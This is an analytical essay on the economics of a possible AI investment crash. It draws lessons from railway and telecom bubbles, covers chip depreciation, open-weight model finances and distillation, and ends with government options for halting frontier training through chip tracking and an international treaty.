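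Even then, few people wanted ordinary railway shares. About four fifths of the money raised in that decade came from bonds, other debt and preference shares, which pay dividends before ordinary shares do. Railways also paid some building contractors with written promises called Lloyd's bonds, which got around the legal limits on borrowing. Expansion therefore resumed long before ordinary shareholders regained confidence, partly because suppliers helped to finance it, as Nvidia has done for some of its customers.

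A fall in share prices doesn't prove that an investment is bad. Railway shares also fell after a smaller mania in the 1830s, but investors who held on eventually earned more than they would have from government bonds.

### Fibre that nobody used

Telecoms companies made a similar mistake about demand in the late 1990s. They believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. At the rate they assumed, traffic would grow a thousandfold in three years rather than eightfold.

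Estimates of spending on fibre networks vary widely. NYU Stern puts the cost of laying 90 million miles of fibre at about $30 billion, and Deseret News gives $35 billion for 100 million miles worldwide. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) gives over $100 billion for American networks alone, perhaps because it includes more years or more equipment. These mileages count each strand separately, so a mile of cable with 100 strands counts as 100 miles.

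Better equipment made the glut much worse. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* reports that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold and new equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold. A network that needed half its potential capacity at the start would have needed 0.4% of it at the end.

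Telecoms companies had borrowed nearly $300 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), so lenders as well as shareholders lost heavily. More than 60 companies had gone bankrupt by 2002. Spending on telecoms equipment had grown 17% a year since 1995, then fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). The fall returned spending to roughly its 1998 level. Companies laid little new fibre for most of the decade, and 2011 was the busiest year since 2000, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*.

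The internet kept growing through the telecoms crash, which hurt equipment suppliers far more than users. Total revenue from telecoms services was still rising afterwards. But four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre was still unused, according to Fortune (2025).

Much of the fibre laid during the telecom bubble may never have carried traffic, because better fibre came on the market before it was used. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, gives this as his impression and says he would like to see real data. Companies had often buried four conduits and run fibre through only one, so they could later pull newer fibre through the others. If he is right, the empty conduits proved more useful than much of the original fibre.

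### When governments lost patience with AI

Governments paid for most early AI research, and the British government lost confidence in it after 1973. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains a survey by the mathematician James Lighthill, who had spent two months reading about the field and talking to researchers. He praised some specialised programs but thought work on general-purpose robots had gone badly. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion". As a program has to know more, the number of combinations it must consider grows so fast that a more powerful computer hardly helps. Large-scale British funding didn't return until the early 1980s.

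American cuts were more selective. The defence research agency DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on programs that could understand speech. One of them, HARPY, may have exceeded its target, but officials disagreed about the tests and cancelled the second five years. Still, DARPA's AI funding for three leading universities hardly fell, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and the agency returned to speech research in 1984.

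Private companies continued the work in the meantime. James and Janet Baker had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon University with DARPA's money. They took it to IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997, once desktop computers were fast enough, Dragon began selling software that could take dictation at a natural pace.

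A second downturn came in the late 1980s. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines (computers built to run a programming language popular in AI) collapsed in 1987, and a large American military programme cancelled new AI spending the following year. Companies kept using expert systems from the 1980s, and had more than 12,000 of them in the late 1990s.

The AI funding cuts of the 1970s are a poor guide to a financial crash. Funders withdrew then because the research had disappointed them, whereas investors today could withdraw while models were still improving. Researchers then could also count on faster computers, because banks, offices and households were paying for them. AI developers are now among the main buyers of the most advanced chips, so a crash in AI would probably slow hardware improvement too.

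### Who owns the chips

Spending by the largest buyers gives a rough count of today's AI chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are investing about $740 billion this year, nearly three times as much as in 2024, which suggests a total of about $1.4 trillion over three years. If two thirds of that went on AI data centres, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, it paid for about 25 gigawatts. A recent Nvidia chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the four companies have bought roughly 12 million chips. Some of them are in unfinished buildings.

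This figure could easily be wrong by half, but it is plausible given that manufacturers shipped 3.85 million AI chips to data centres in 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Oracle, SpaceX, the neoclouds and Chinese companies own several million more.

The same four companies account for about 77% of this year's planned capital spending by the American companies discussed so far. Oracle accounts for about 10%, SpaceX for about 9%, and CoreWeave for 4%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. If either went bankrupt, the cloud companies would keep those chips and could rent them to someone else or use them for their own models. A forced sale is more likely at a neocloud, but even the largest neocloud owns only a small share of the total.

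Most of these chips are new. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of it is less than a year old and 91% is less than two years old. A buyer in an early crash would get fairly modern machines. If nobody bought new ones, most of the stock would be three to four years old three years later.

### Three years or six

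Companies and their critics disagree about how long a chip remains worth owning. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and rents for $2 an hour. Electricity costs 13 cents an hour, and the building, staff and repairs cost another 30 cents. If customers rent the chip every hour of the year, the owner has about $13,750 left after these costs. Accountants then subtract depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over the years the chip is expected to be useful. Over six years, depreciation is $6,667 a year and the owner reports an annual profit of about $7,100, but over three years it is $13,333 and the profit falls to about $400.

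Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of servers over five or six years, but the investor Harris Kupperman thinks AI data centres become obsolete sooner. According to Transformer, he first estimated that the industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on its 2025 investment. He then raised the figure to $320 billion or more because of the shorter lifespan. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that owners may expect only three to five years of use.

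Breakdowns are unlikely to put most AI chips out of use within five years. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta recorded about 220 faults in the chips or their memory over 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year. Many such faults don't destroy the chip, but even if every one did, 62% of the chips would survive five years of training.

Chips more often become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less. The owner in the example should keep the chip running until the rent falls below the 43 cents an hour it costs to run. That takes three years if rents fall 40% a year, a little over four if they fall 30%, and almost seven if they fall 20%. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different markets.

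Nvidia's H100 chip cost as much as $8 an hour to rent in 2023 but only about $2 by late 2024, as supply caught up with demand. CoreWeave raised rents on older chips this year, which shows that those chips can still do valuable work. But it did so during a shortage, so the increases are weak evidence of what the chips would earn in a glut.

Resale prices should swing more than rents. Suppose the $40,000 chip has three years of use left and a buyer wants a 10% annual return. The chip is worth about $34,000 at a steady rent of $2 an hour, but about $12,000 at $1. Halving the rent cuts the resale value by nearly two thirds because the running costs stay the same.

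A crash could also keep chips in use longer. They become obsolete quickly because Nvidia and its rivals keep introducing better ones, which they can afford to do while customers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If that spending fell and new designs came less often, owners would have less reason to replace the chips they had.

### What a bankruptcy sale would change

Suppose the owner of the $40,000 chip goes bankrupt and a buyer gets it for 30% of the original price, or $12,000. The next table shows the hourly rent each owner needs to cover all costs and earn 10% a year.

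| | First owner, five years of use | Buyer, five more years | Buyer, three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Electricity | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Building, staff and repairs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rent needed | 1.63 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The buyer can charge 40% to 52% less and still earn the same return on its money, because the first owner's lenders and shareholders have paid for the difference. A buyer with spare room and staff would have to cover only electricity and the purchase price, and could charge 49 to 68 cents.

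Chips would sell at 30% of cost only if buyers expected to rent them out at low prices. If investors stopped funding a neocloud while its customers still wanted computing power, rivals would bid for its machines and their price would stay high. The new owner would have no reason to charge customers less. Cheap computing would come from a fall in demand, which would also leave developers with less money to spend on it.

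People who run existing models would gain the most. A few linked chips can hold one copy of a large model and answer requests without any other machines, so a company can buy chips in small lots and spread them across several buildings. If a company that hosts open-weight models rented chips at 98 cents instead of $1.63, it could cut its prices by up to 40%.

Developers that copy older models would also gain, but less than the discount suggests. With $10 million, a developer could rent 6.1 million chip-hours at the old price and 10.2 million at the new one. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improve sixfold each year, and at that rate, waiting about three and a half months would bring the same gain.

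Training a new frontier model on second-hand chips is harder because so many chips have to work together. Groups of chips process different pieces of text, and each group calculates corrections to the model's parameters. The groups then combine their corrections before moving on. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections takes up two terabytes if each correction is stored in two bytes. Sending that set between two cities at 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds. If the calculations between exchanges take 20 seconds, the chips spend almost nine tenths of their time waiting.

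Developers can exchange corrections less often, and the largest companies connect their sites with much faster links. A buyer could also avoid the problem by taking over a whole data centre with its network in place. But each leader would need a $190 billion training system in 2028 to stay on trend, and even at 30% of the original price, that system would cost $57 billion.

Universities and small companies don't have $57 billion, but Alphabet does, since that is 28% of what it may invest this year. Transformer suggests that rich companies could buy computing power after a crash for a small fraction of its original price and speed up their own research. Companies with other profits might then take the lead from developers that depend on investors, though the cheap computing power would be only a one-off gain.

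### What lasts longer than a chip

Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London who studies technological revolutions, doubts that AI data centres resemble railways. She told Transformer that railways, canals and the telegraph gave businesses access to many more customers. Bubbles helped because investors paid for a complete network before anyone could make a profit from part of it. She compares AI data centres to expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants, which add to production.

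Her distinction explains why half a railway is worth much less than half the price of a whole one, whereas half of an AI company's chips can do half the work. A crash that stopped construction early would therefore waste less in AI than on a railway. But her distinction is about what assets do rather than how long they last, and a steel plant can also outlive its first owner. The shorter life of chips is a better reason to expect an AI crash to leave less of use than Britain's railway crash did.

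The rest of a data centre ages more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that everything apart from servers and electricity, including buildings, power equipment and cooling, makes up at most a third of the yearly cost. These parts are the closest match for the spare conduits of the 1990s. A later owner could replace the old chips and avoid years of waiting for planning permission and a grid connection.

Greenstein is less hopeful about a second use, because AI chips are inefficient at ordinary computing and many of the buildings stand where land and power are cheap rather than near customers. But location may matter less than he thinks. A reader of the article replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer. A remote data centre could therefore serve most users if its chips were suitable.

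Electricity companies expect to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to supply data centres. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if the data centres closed, other customers who needed the electricity could use the new power plants, and that long-distance transmission lines would be helpful in many circumstances. He thinks much of the local equipment would be unnecessary. Unless data-centre owners had agreed to pay for that equipment, households and other businesses might have to.

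Trained models don't wear out. Open-weight models would stay in use, while a closed model would pass to whoever bought the bankrupt company. The buyer could rent it out, release it or keep it for its own use. The model's knowledge of the world would slowly go out of date, but it could still write software or produce training data for smaller models.

Methods last longest if enough people know them. Ideas from Lisp influenced Java and other widely used programming languages long after the market for Lisp machines had collapsed. The leading AI developers now publish much less than Lisp researchers did, so more of their knowledge would leave with their staff. A crash would at least make those people cheaper to hire, as the dot-com crash did with programmers after 2000, and some would take their knowledge to universities, cloud companies and developers of open models.

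## Whether open-model developers can advance on their own

After a crash, developers of open-weight models could hire some of those people and rent cheaper chips, but so far they have not advanced the frontier. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai now make most of the strongest open models. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four.

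### How far behind they are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's top open model on its Capabilities Index. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

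That rule favors open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their margins of error overlap so much that K2.6 probably counts as level. If an open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

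Developers may also tune open models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* also examines private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may come from testers using outside hosts that run the open models badly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in July 2026, but it tested only hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also asked models to attack a simulated company network, which involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker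 evidence because it has few such networks.

Open models had narrowed their lag, which AISI had measured at six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The lag may have grown again since then. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps in April, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open developers would match them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months, even for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Moonshot's Kimi K3 does better than GLM-5.2 but remains far behind the leading American models on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

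But many customers don't need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They add that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model for valuable work in early 2025.

### Why a short lag doesn't show independence

An open-model developer that learned everything from the leading developers could trail them by as little as one that worked independently. The difference would show only when the leaders stopped advancing.

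Developers have caught up fastest when a leader had just shown them what was possible. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked. The team's program scored 80.3% on a standard comparison, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

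A developer at the frontier, by contrast, has to find out for itself which ideas are worth a large training run. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with little compute to be better at this. They have a stronger motive to save compute, and DeepSeek has invented several useful methods, but the leaders can run more experiments and usually pay researchers more.

Open developers also learn from each other. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports that people in the industry say DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with further training. That account is second-hand and probably too simple. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's and Z.ai's models took about as much computing to train as DeepSeek's, so these companies seem to pay for large runs of their own. But if most of the new methods come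 from DeepSeek, progress in open models depends heavily on one company.

### What a leading open model costs

DeepSeek's V3 is famous for having cost $5.576 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the figure beside the 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips that it paid for. That is exactly $2 an hour, so the famous figure is a rental price for the chips in one training run. At the same price, other open models whose chip-hours are known would have cost similar amounts:

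| Model | Developer | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public universities | About 6 million | $12 million |

Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's V3. If Moonshot paid as much per calculation as DeepSeek, its training run cost about $10 million.

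These figures leave out most of the expense of developing a model. DeepSeek's report on V3 said that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu put the final run's share of R&D compute spending at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its R&D compute for V3 cost between $25 million and $45 million. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, staff at MiniMax and Z.ai cost another 34% to 39% of what those companies spent on R&D compute. Adding staff costs at the same rate would bring DeepSeek's total to between $33 million and $63 million, six to eleven times the widely quoted figure.

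A developer that buys its chips also needs far more money at the start. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server cost, they would have cost $82 million, although DeepSeek could reuse them for its next model.

Even the higher estimates are small beside the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index in January 2026, almost six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the training compute that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, they would account for about a 2.3-fold saving between the two models, leaving roughly a fivefold saving unexplained. Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative and could be too high, but Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may also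 have saved compute by learning from stronger models.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model trains on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error how to solve each problem. Distillation also takes little data. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, or 800,000 worked examples, to pass R1's skills to smaller models. At $10 per million tokens, buying that much text from a closed developer would cost $40,000. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and alleged at least 10 million exchanges in MiniMax's case. Those exchanges might contain 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1 million at the same price. That is less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025.

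Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, which is hard to prove from outside. Some researchers look for one model's characteristic words and phrases in the output of other models. One reading of their results is that DeepSeek first trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's. Epoch AI puts little weight on this method, partly because there are also suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's text.

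How much compute distillation saves depends on how broad the student's abilities have to be. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a test of competition mathematics, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on PhD-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. For broad abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which is too little to make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. The developer also has to train the student through trial and error on long tasks, because learning from collected answers can't fully replace that training.

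American and British government testers suggested distillation as one reason Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits, according to The Decoder. A model trained on another model's answers would have few exploits to learn from if that other model refused to write them. Leading developers could cause the same problem more widely by not releasing their best models.

### If the leaders stopped

If the leading developers released no more models, open developers would still be four to eight months behind and would have no new models to learn from. If distillation had been cutting the compute they needed by a factor of three, better methods would have to make up for the loss. That would take about seven months if those methods reduced the compute needed sixfold a year. Open developers would then reach the present frontier in roughly a year, assuming that methods kept improving that quickly without the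 leaders' research.

Beyond that point, they would have to pay for their own discoveries. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a developer with a tenth of the compute for experiments finds improvements a tenth as fast if λ is 1. Its algorithms would improve about 1.13-fold a year, compared with the recent rate of 3.5-fold. If five such developers published everything and never repeated each other's experiments, their algorithms would improve about 1.9-fold a year.

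This may be somewhat too pessimistic, because about half of the improvements Barnett studied took very little compute to discover. But open developers would need more chips to train larger models, and American export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy them. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. Z.ai has begun to move to Chinese chips, and tested its cheap GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on them, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

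Open developers could get some of the missing money from the leaders' customers. If Anthropic closed and 5% of its $17 billion in quarterly revenue went to open developers, they would gain $850 million a quarter, more than three times what Z.ai and MiniMax together earned in the first half of the year. They would need many more chips to serve those customers, though a leader's bankruptcy would free up some. Open developers would gain much less if the leaders stopped because customers had lost interest in AI.

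### Who pays for free models

A developer that gives away a model must compete for customers with companies that host it without having paid for any research. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show how this works. The table covers the first half of the year, with Z.ai's figures converted from yuan at the late-August exchange rate.

| January–June 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
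| Growth in revenue over a year | 400% | 283% |
| R&D spending | $312 million | $297 million |
| Growth in R&D spending over a year | 37% | 139% |
| Net loss | $297 million | $358 million |

Z.ai and MiniMax each spent more than $2 on R&D for every dollar of revenue. Over the same period, Anthropic spent about 36 cents per dollar of revenue on research computing, or somewhat more with staff included. Without research, Z.ai would have roughly broken even, but MiniMax would still have lost about $36 million, because its gross profit was only $20.8 million, according to MiniMax (2026), and its sales and administrative costs came to $57 million. Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço da corrida* (2026) is therefore too generous in calling MiniMax's operations self-sustaining.

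Investors cover the difference. MiniMax raised about $614 million in its January listing, but its cash grew by only $273 million in the first half, which suggests it used about $340 million. In July it raised another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) through a share sale and a bond, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. It then had around $3.4 billion, which would last until about the middle of 2028 if its adjusted loss kept doubling every year.

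Z.ai is in a stronger position. It raised $4 billion by selling shares in July, enough to cover more than six years of losses at the first-half rate. Exame reports that Z.ai increased its prices by 83% in the first quarter and that use of its models still grew fivefold. J.P. Morgan expects the company to make an adjusted profit by 2028.

These accounts are direct evidence that developers can keep operating, and even expand their research, without profit, but they are poor evidence of what would happen without investors. MiniMax's shares had fallen almost 80% from their March peak by August, according to wallstreet-online's *MiniMax vervierfacht Umsatz* (2026), and Z.ai's had lost nearly half their value since June. Both companies raised money in July, before the autumn sell-off. At a much lower share price, they would have to sell much larger stakes to raise the same amount again.

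Other open developers have richer backers. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and Alibaba can fund its Qwen models with revenue from online shopping and cloud computing. A cloud company can also benefit from giving a model away. If a model that costs $50 million brings in $200 million of extra cloud sales at a 30% margin, the company makes $10 million after paying for the model. It makes less if customers run the model on a rival's cloud.

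A parent company can keep a model closed when that suits it. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba gives away most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then released Muse Spark without the weights. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. If money became scarce, more developers might close their models to protect their revenue, and open models could fall behind even while development continued.

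Mistral, the best-known European developer of open models, announced a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, contributed €1.3 billion. ASML could benefit from a European AI industry even if Mistral earned little, because AI developers need advanced chips. Mistral is privately held, so outsiders know less about its losses than about Z.ai's or MiniMax's.

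Governments can easily afford to train followers' models. Apertus, a model from Swiss public universities, took about as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, and China's two national funds for chips and AI could pay for thousands of such runs at an estimated $12 million each. State buyers also support Z.ai, which gets about 74% of its revenue from systems it installs on the premises of Chinese state-owned companies and financial institutions, according to Exame. These buyers may pay extra to keep their data in-house, and may continue paying after ordinary investors lose interest.

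### Running, adapting and training

Running an existing open model takes much less hardware than developing the next one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent example, has 284 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, which reduces computation. All the parameters must still be in memory, where they would take up 142 gigabytes at four bits each. The actual figure is somewhat higher because DeepSeek stores some of them at eight bits.

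*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on a single server with AMD's MI250 accelerators, a 2021 design. Some runs used only four of the server's processors, equivalent to two accelerators, with 256 gigabytes of memory in total. A university department or a small company could afford that hardware.

Adapting a model means training it further for a particular task or language. The method that needs the least hardware leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Training every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software also stores corrections and running averages. V4-Flash would therefore need about 4.5 terabytes, the combined memory of at least 57 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

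Training from scratch needs about the same memory but many more calculations, roughly six for each active parameter and token. If DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on twice as much text as V3, it needed about 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. At V3's speed, 2,048 chips would have taken about 40 days. The hardware for each task would then look roughly like this:

| Task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Memory | Chips | Time |
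|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | At least 142 GB | 2 AMD MI250s | Seconds to minutes per answer |
| Train a small set of extra parameters | Somewhat more | 8 with 80 GB each | Hours to days |
| Change every parameter | 4.5 TB | At least 57 with 80 GB each | Days to weeks |
| Train it from scratch | 4.5 TB | 2,048 | About 40 days |

Adapting an existing model can cost a few hundred dollars. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports training models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. Each run took between 9 and 38 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about $150 to $610 at $2 per chip-hour, not counting failed runs. A much larger project, which adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages, took about 76,000 chip-hours and would have cost around $150,000, by the figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

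These projects can make a model more useful without making it more capable than frontier models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, over 200 times the figure for V4-Flash.

### Training over the internet

Some developers hope to avoid large data centres by linking chips in many places over ordinary internet connections. Exchanging updates after every training step would be far too slow, so each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The sites can also compress the data they send. The copies diverge a little between exchanges, which makes training somewhat less efficient.

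The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²² calculations. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, followed in 2026. Participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using nearly 5 × 10²³ calculations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. That is still about a twelfth of the calculations used for Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of those used for Grok 4.

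Participants with ordinary internet connections would still need powerful computers. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes up more than a terabyte during training, so each participant needs something close to a data-centre server. If funding collapsed and frontier training runs stopped growing, internet projects that grew tenfold every year would take three years to reach the scale of Grok 4. They would also have to find participants willing to pay for the chips and electricity. At DeepSeek's $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size would cost over $800 million.

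## Whether governments could still halt development

If poor returns were the only constraint, Alphabet could still train whatever it could afford, and other developers could start again once investors returned. To halt development deliberately, governments would have to stop Alphabet too, and keep it from resuming while customers were still willing to pay for better models.

Governments could stop new training much more easily than they could withdraw the models people already have. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone who has downloaded one can copy it onto a hard drive, and no government can recall those copies.

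A government could order a company to switch off a closed model, but the company couldn't easily prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Training leaves many copies on different chips, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. He would therefore leave existing models in use and prevent the training of dangerous new ones.

If governments halted development, companies could still sell their current models, and if the halt covered every rival, none would lose customers to a better model. Anthropic would make a large profit at first because it would no longer be paying to develop new models, but it might not be able to meet its $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases if its models stopped improving.

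### Few suppliers and large buildings

A large training run needs advanced chips, a site to house them and a lot of power, and few companies can supply the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

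Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or stop production. They don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

Finding the chips companies have already bought is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but it identified which buildings house them for only 15%. It used public information and looked only for the largest sites, so governments should be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

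Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample was small. If the recent trend continues, each leading developer would need a five-gigawatt training system in 2028, with 500 times the power draw of the smallest site that satellites find reliably.

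### What a full agreement would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, and they want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. The main limits are:

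| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ calculations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² calculations, up to those limits | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with fewer than 10²² calculations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a monitored site |

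These limits are far below the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimates, training xAI's Grok 4 took 500 times as many calculations as the ban allows, and even DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as many. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

The limit on clusters is meant to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week at full speed to perform 10²² calculations, two years to perform 10²⁴, and 1,000 years to train Grok 4.

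Before a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its code and data. Inspectors from both countries would be on site, and either country could refuse permission. The inspectors would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, since a new method would be a sign of banned research.

The treaty would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms would otherwise make small training runs dangerous. Members would enforce it against outsiders with export controls and sanctions, and could take stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. Taiwan's uncertain diplomatic status need not keep TSMC outside the treaty, because Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

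Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it when they wrote it in 2025, but they admit the political will didn't exist. They also think the United States and China both have to take part. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Hidden chips and falling limits

Smuggled chips are a particular problem for inspectors because they may leave no sales or shipping records. The next table shows what a government or company could do with a hidden cluster, assuming its chips run at 40% of their peak speed. The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

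| H100-equivalents | How easy the site is to find | Time to reach the treaty's 10²⁴ limit | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's | 1 month | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless the owner disguises it | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 5 months |

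Inspectors therefore have a good chance of stopping anyone from secretly training a model on Grok 4's scale, but a much poorer chance of enforcing the treaty's own limit, because a site that satellites can't distinguish from an ordinary building could exceed that limit in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI chips and found that the proposals deal more with monitoring known chips than with finding hidden ones.

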